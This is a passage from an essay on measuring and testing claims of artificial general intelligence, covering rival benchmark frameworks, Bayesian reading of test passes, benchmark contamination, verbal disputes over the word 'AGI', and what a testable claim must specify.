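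This corrects several weaknesses of the 57% score. It compares systems with real people's results, includes the uncertainty in each estimate, and doesn't obscure a zero score by averaging. It also covers some abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. One is prospective memory, such as remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop, which a system needs to work unsupervised for a week.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means scoring below the median, most people don't match it either, because only half the sample can score above the median in any one faculty, and fewer will do so in all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. The scores are related, so the real proportion would be higher, but a machine could still fail this standard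 while having more even abilities than most people in the sample.

The framework also treats workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues think a search engine hides a model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are an example of this dependence. They also note that a test of historical knowledge stops measuring memory once the system can look up the answers, so the tools allowed must depend on the purpose of each test.

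| | Compared with | How the evidence is combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Individual people | Overall judgement | Language models have general intelligence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Average of ten domains | GPT-5 at 57% |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults skilled at each task | Minimum performance on most tasks | Chatbots of 2023 at level 1 |
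| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults with secondary education | Ten separate percentiles | None yet for a real system |

### Which disagreements are about the facts?

Many of these disputes combine a question that an experiment could answer with one that it could not.

| Subject | Question about the system | Question about the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Can it use on Friday what it learned on Monday? | Does general intelligence require this, and do saved notes count? |
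| Transfer | Does learning in one field help it in another? | How much transfer is enough, given that people often fail too? |
| Errors | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | How reliable does it have to be? |
| Goals | Does it notice and pursue problems that nobody gave it? | Is initiative part of intelligence? |
| Mechanism | What happens inside it when it solves an unfamiliar problem? | Does this matter if the answers are good? |
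| Human comparison | How well do people do on the same tasks? | Should the standard be one person, a typical person or a skilled one? |

Chen and colleagues could accept every GPT-5 score in the table and keep their conclusion. They could treat the zero for storing memories as Duffy did, as a disability that leaves general intelligence intact. Hendrycks and colleagues could also accept the olympiad medals, since they had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a general intelligence needs every major human ability, or only enough of them to do what people normally take as proof of it.

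The facts matter more for transfer and for errors. If a model couldn't solve any problem unlike those in its training data, the four academics would have to withdraw premise 4, because people can solve some problems unlike any they have seen. If models learned new jobs as quickly as people and kept the skills, Conner and Freschi would lose much of their case. Neither result would change Maudlin's view.

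Researchers also have the fewest good tests for these questions. When DeepMind announced its framework in March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in testing. It offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these abilities.

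## What would make the claim testable?

Better tests of learning, attention and metacognition would fill the gaps that DeepMind identified. People would still have to decide what passing them shows, because a system can often pass the same test by more than one method.

### What a pass proves

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that no benchmark can show that a system is generally intelligent. He objects to an inference that people seldom write out:

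1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. This system passed the test.
3. So this system has general intelligence.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the system may have passed the test for another reason. In Roitblat's comparison, you can't tell who took cookies from a jar just from seeing that they're missing.

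He describes how this could happen with the ARC-AGI puzzles. A company could generate a huge number of coloured grids, then pay people to pick out the sensible puzzles and label the rule behind each one. If it trained a model on their work, the model's correct answers would come from reasoning that people had already done, as with Block's lookup table. The company could not cover every possible puzzle, since a single 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can take 10<sup>900</sup> forms, but it would need to cover only the kinds likely to appear in the test.

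Roitblat is right that the inference is invalid, but nearly every inference from evidence is invalid when stated as a proof. A rash is evidence that a child has measles, because children with measles have a rash far more often than other children do, but it isn't proof, because other illnesses cause rashes too. Similarly, a pass is evidence of general intelligence if general systems pass more often than narrow ones.

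Suppose that 10 of every 100 systems called general really are general, so the odds are 1 to 9 before any test. Suppose also that general systems pass a certain test 90% of the time and narrow ones 30%. Nine of the 10 general systems would pass, along with 27 of the 90 narrow ones, so 9 of the 36 systems that pass are general, or 25%. Each further pass on an independent test with the same pass rates triples the odds again. Two passes make them even, and three make them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

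A failure on this test would be even more informative. Only one general system fails it, compared with 63 narrow ones, so a failure cuts the probability that a system is general from 10% to below 2%. On a harder test that general systems pass 30% of the time and narrow ones 10%, a pass would still triple the odds, but a failure would lower the probability only to 8%. Turing saw his imitation game as this kind of test, where a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure.

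The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Roitblat thinks the claim that current models have general intelligence is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Someone who starts by giving it a 1 in 1,000 chance would reach only 2.6% after three passes, and would need seven to get above 50%. Two people can therefore read the same results correctly and still disagree, although enough good evidence should bring their estimates closer.

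Training on the test weakens the evidence because it helps narrow systems pass. Repeating similar tests also weakens the evidence because a trick that works once will probably work again.

| Situation | Probability after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests that nobody has trained for | 25% | 75% |
| Training raises narrow systems' pass rate from 30% to 60% | 14% | 27% |
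| Training raises it to 90%, the same as for general systems | 10% | 10% |
| The later tests resemble the first, so narrow systems that passed it pass each of the others 80% of the time, and general systems 95% | 25% | 32% |

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two studies in which the average correlations between models' scores on different tests were 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one common factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

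These correlations have two possible explanations. Models may do well on many tests because they share a general ability, which is what the tests are meant to measure. Or they may do well because developers prepared them for all the tests with similar material, in which case passing ten tests may be little more evidence of general ability than passing one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that models do share much of their training data, and that developers work towards benchmarks they know about.

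A test from an unfamiliar source helps to separate these explanations. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one, the system searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that earlier searches should have ruled out. On the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also got a text description that added no new information. The 11 people who took the test showed no significant effect of this kind, though that is a small group. Another mathematics exam would not have exposed GPT-5's weakness.

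### Why partial progress is hard to measure

The 30% figure for narrow systems was an assumption. To find the real figure for a test, somebody has to try to build a narrow system that passes it. Playing chess well looked like strong evidence of general intelligence until Deep Blue's designers built a narrow system that could do it.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, found the same difficulty with several proposed tests. In these tests, a system would have to walk into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee, answer questions about a story, pass an elementary school reading curriculum, or learn an arbitrary video game. Each test seemed to some researchers to contain the core of the problem, while others suspected that a narrow program could pass it. They could find out only if many people tried hard for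 a long time.

Goertzel and his colleague Jared Wigmore thought there might be a deeper reason why nobody had found a good test of partial progress. Their explanation goes like this:

1. Human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. Suppose there are ten.
2. A system with eight of them is badly impaired, and one with only six can hardly do anything.
3. A component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that does a single job alone.
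4. So for any particular task, some simple narrow program will do better than the six-component system.
5. Any test of partial progress will therefore favour narrow programs over an unfinished general intelligence.

They called this "tricky cognitive synergy". They admitted that they had proved nothing and that real designs would not divide so neatly into ten parts.

People who discussed the post proposed ways around the problem. Richard Loosemore, who in 2007 had challenged the AGI list to define intelligence, wanted to see a record of how a system had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a developer could program in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually. Russell Wallace explained the problem more simply, saying that one test reveals little about a system meant to do many things. Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate lots of tests, as Legg had done. Goertzel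 answered that somebody would still have to weight the tests, and that different weights would rank different systems first.

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that a lack of impressive early results doesn't necessarily mean a project is on the wrong path. This conclusion was convenient for them because their own system was unfinished, and Murray could have used the same argument to defend his program. They insisted that they would have welcomed a good test. But their explanation fits a hopeless project as well as a promising one, so it gives outsiders no reason to believe in either.

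It also implies that an unfinished general system should do badly at almost everything until most of its parts are in place. Language models have not developed like that. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 got zero for storing memories but full marks for mathematics, reading and writing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives each of 19 models a single score based on five benchmarks, with the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86. These systems improved step by step on all five benchmarks despite large gaps in their abilities.

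A defender of the explanation could answer that language models are huge collections of narrow skills, and that their success is what tricky cognitive synergy predicts. This answer would be more convincing if the defender also named something such models will never do. There is a little evidence that their progress has become less even. One common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later figure comes from just four models, so the drop may not be meaningful.

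The results since 2011 therefore count against the idea that a general system is nearly useless without a few of its parts, but not against the more modest point that a narrow program may be able to win any single test.

### Designing a better benchmark

Other researchers were more hopeful about measuring progress. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Brandon Rohrer, then at Sandia National Laboratories, wanted a scale that would work for both the crudest system and one that surpassed people. He listed seven properties the scale should have. Most proposed tests fall short on at least one of them.

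| Property | What it requires | Where the difficulty shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A high score means that researchers have achieved what they wanted | Chess, which a machine won without general intelligence |
| Breadth | Success takes many kinds of problem solving | ARC-AGI, which consists of grid puzzles and games |
| Specificity | The result is a quantity | The Turing test, if the only result is pass or fail |
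| Low cost | People can afford to run it | Ng's test, which takes days of a judge's time |
| Simplicity | Someone with a high-school education can understand it | Legg and Hutter's measure |
| Range | It suits both primitive and advanced systems | The first ARC-AGI, which early models could barely attempt and later ones nearly completed |
| Task focus | Only performance counts, whatever the method | Wang's definition, which depends on how a system gets its results |

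It is easy to choose a bad measure of fitness. Rohrer imagined a company that measured its concern for employees by counting injuries, and so would score best if nobody did any work. He also noted that rats sometimes beat people at weighing risk against reward, so on a benchmark made up of such problems, a machine could raise its score by going from human-level to rat-level performance.

His last property conflicts with Roitblat's argument and Loosemore's suggestion, because both men wanted to know how a system had succeeded. Rohrer had a good reason for ignoring methods. Researchers tend to overrate the tools they know and underrate the others, and he hoped that a shared task would keep them honest in their claims about one another. But he also agreed with the common view that winning through specialised tricks or large amounts of hand-coded knowledge is a kind of cheating, and a score alone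 doesn't reveal either. Tasks that nobody could have prepared for are the best compromise, because a trick for one kind of task is unlikely to work on them.

### Banning the disputed word

Even with an ideal benchmark, people would still have to decide what score counts as general intelligence. The term is vague in the way "tall" is. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, but nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall. Likewise, Murray's 2002 program, with its 36 words, was clearly not a general intelligence. For borderline cases, people can agree on an arbitrary threshold, as countries do with the voting age, or report the score without saying whether it qualifies.

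Ambiguity is a different problem, because it involves more than one scale. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but he doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

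Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He offers a method for detecting such disputes:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a statement in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of the original argument.
3. If they find one, they should argue about that. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

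If Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. had to avoid the terms "general intelligence" and "AGI", they could accept the same facts about GPT-5. They might still disagree about whether a model that keeps no lasting memories could manage a project for six months. That question is about the model, and an employer could answer it by giving the model such a project.

Chalmers also suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. AGI<sub>1</sub> could mean doing most of the mental tasks that an individual person can do, and AGI<sub>2</sub> could mean matching a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. Both groups might then accept that GPT-5 was close to AGI<sub>1</sub> and far from AGI<sub>2</sub>.

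Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded under a definition based purely on performance, but failed under DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and Chollet's definition. The result was unclear under OpenAI's economic definition because there was too little evidence of machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so others might score some of them differently. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to unstated differences in definition.

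Banning the word "intelligence" would not end every dispute. Maudlin and the four academics could stop using it and still disagree about whether a language model understands anything. If "understand" were banned too, they might have no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers allows for such cases. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would make moral arguments impossible to express, but the arguments would still be about something. He thinks such cases are rare and involve only very basic concepts. Whether understanding is one of those concepts is open to argument.

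Other disputes are verbal but still matter. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples, since the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" can change people's lives. As long as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained the AGI clause, the two companies could not have settled a disagreement over "AGI" by dropping the word, because Microsoft's rights depended on what it meant.

### Should researchers give up on AGI?

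Some researchers would like to ban the word for longer. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should no longer organise itself around AGI. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to bad experiments, including claims that no result could refute.
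- Definitions present choices about what society should value as purely technical.
- Researchers adopt goals because of money, fashion or luck.
- Developers call a tool "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- The people whom the technology will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by "generality". A system may, for example, perform many tasks, be trainable for any task, or handle data unlike anything in its training. A system can be general in one of these ways and not in another, and most researchers don't specify in their papers which they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them.

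These may be faults in how people define AGI, which better definitions could fix. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because they hope it will unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term raises so much hope and fear that even a careful definition would encourage hype.

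Another reply is that Goertzel and Voss took up the term AGI because they thought a field with many specific goals had neglected the ability to handle new ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that "learn an unfamiliar job in a week" is itself a specific goal, which researchers can pursue without using the term. That seems right, but this goal still includes most of what Goertzel and Voss wanted.

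*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also proposes a different goal, partly because it disputes that human abilities are general. It rejects the objection that this is only a dispute about words, because how a field defines its goal affects what people build.

These arguments are stronger against AGI as a goal than against testing claims about it. Researchers can choose other goals, but they can't stop a company from announcing that it has built AGI. Investors and governments will want to know whether to believe the announcement.

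### What a claim has to state

People who define intelligence differently can still test a claim if it is detailed enough for them to agree on whether it came true. The table shows what an imaginary company might state if it claimed to have a machine that could learn office work.

| What to state | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| The sense of "solved" | An existing machine can learn and do office jobs when someone assigns them |
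| The comparison group | Adults who have finished secondary school, are new to each job and get the same training |
| Tasks the developer has not seen | Ten jobs that outsiders invent after the company has stopped changing the system |
| Who runs the test | A university team that has no financial interest in the result and will publish it either way |
| Resources and help | The version on sale, its usual tools, $500 of computing for each job, and no adjustments by engineers |
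| What counts as failure | The machine does worse than the median person in three or more jobs after two weeks |

**The sense of "solved"** determines whether people should look for, say, a proof about an ideal agent or a record of completed office work. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition should state whether a system has to set its own goals. If the definition leaves this out, a judge can't tell whether to count work that somebody asked for.

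A testable claim has to specify which people the machine is compared with, because a machine might translate better than 90% of all adults and worse than nearly every professional translator. The people also have to take the same test. In Haznitrama and colleagues' text version of a well-known pattern test, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the questions correctly when it had to write its own answers. Nine people averaged 44%, so GPT-5's score was better than it looks on its own.

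The test should use tasks the developer has not seen. Otherwise, the developer can raise a narrow system's chance of passing until a pass is no longer evidence of general intelligence. The tasks should also be of different kinds. Roitblat notes that a pocket calculator can solve an almost unlimited number of problems, all of the same type. The range of tasks has to be fixed before the test so that the claimant can't drop the ones the system did badly on.

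A company that profits if its system passes the test may choose easy tasks or generous judges, even unintentionally. Aguilera Briones compares this to a firm writing its own safety standard, but stresses that a financial interest doesn't make a result false. Outsiders need to know who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. Any rule change should apply only to later tests.

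Some of the intelligence in a result may belong to the people who prepared the system. Roitblat gives the example of Bongard problems, in which the solver sees six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and has to say what the feature is. One programmer got a neural network to do fairly well on them, but only after he changed the task to choosing which of two pictures matched a group and trained the network on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat also describes a medical study in which a language model appeared to diagnose patients better than doctors using the same model. The researchers had spent a long time perfecting their prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes.

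Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a machine must get rid of it to be generally intelligent. That is too strict, since people depend on teachers and textbooks and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for it. Help with the particular task in the test matters most. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and which models they tried before the experiment. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the best one will overestimate how well the system works without an expert.

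*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. A report gets full credit only if developers also state whether they registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

In the earlier example, three passes on independent tests raised the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 75%. But if the company ran ten such tests and announced any three that its system passed, the same three passes would raise the probability to only about 15%. Nearly every general system could pass at least three of the ten, but so could about 62% of narrow systems, even though they pass each test only 30% of the time.
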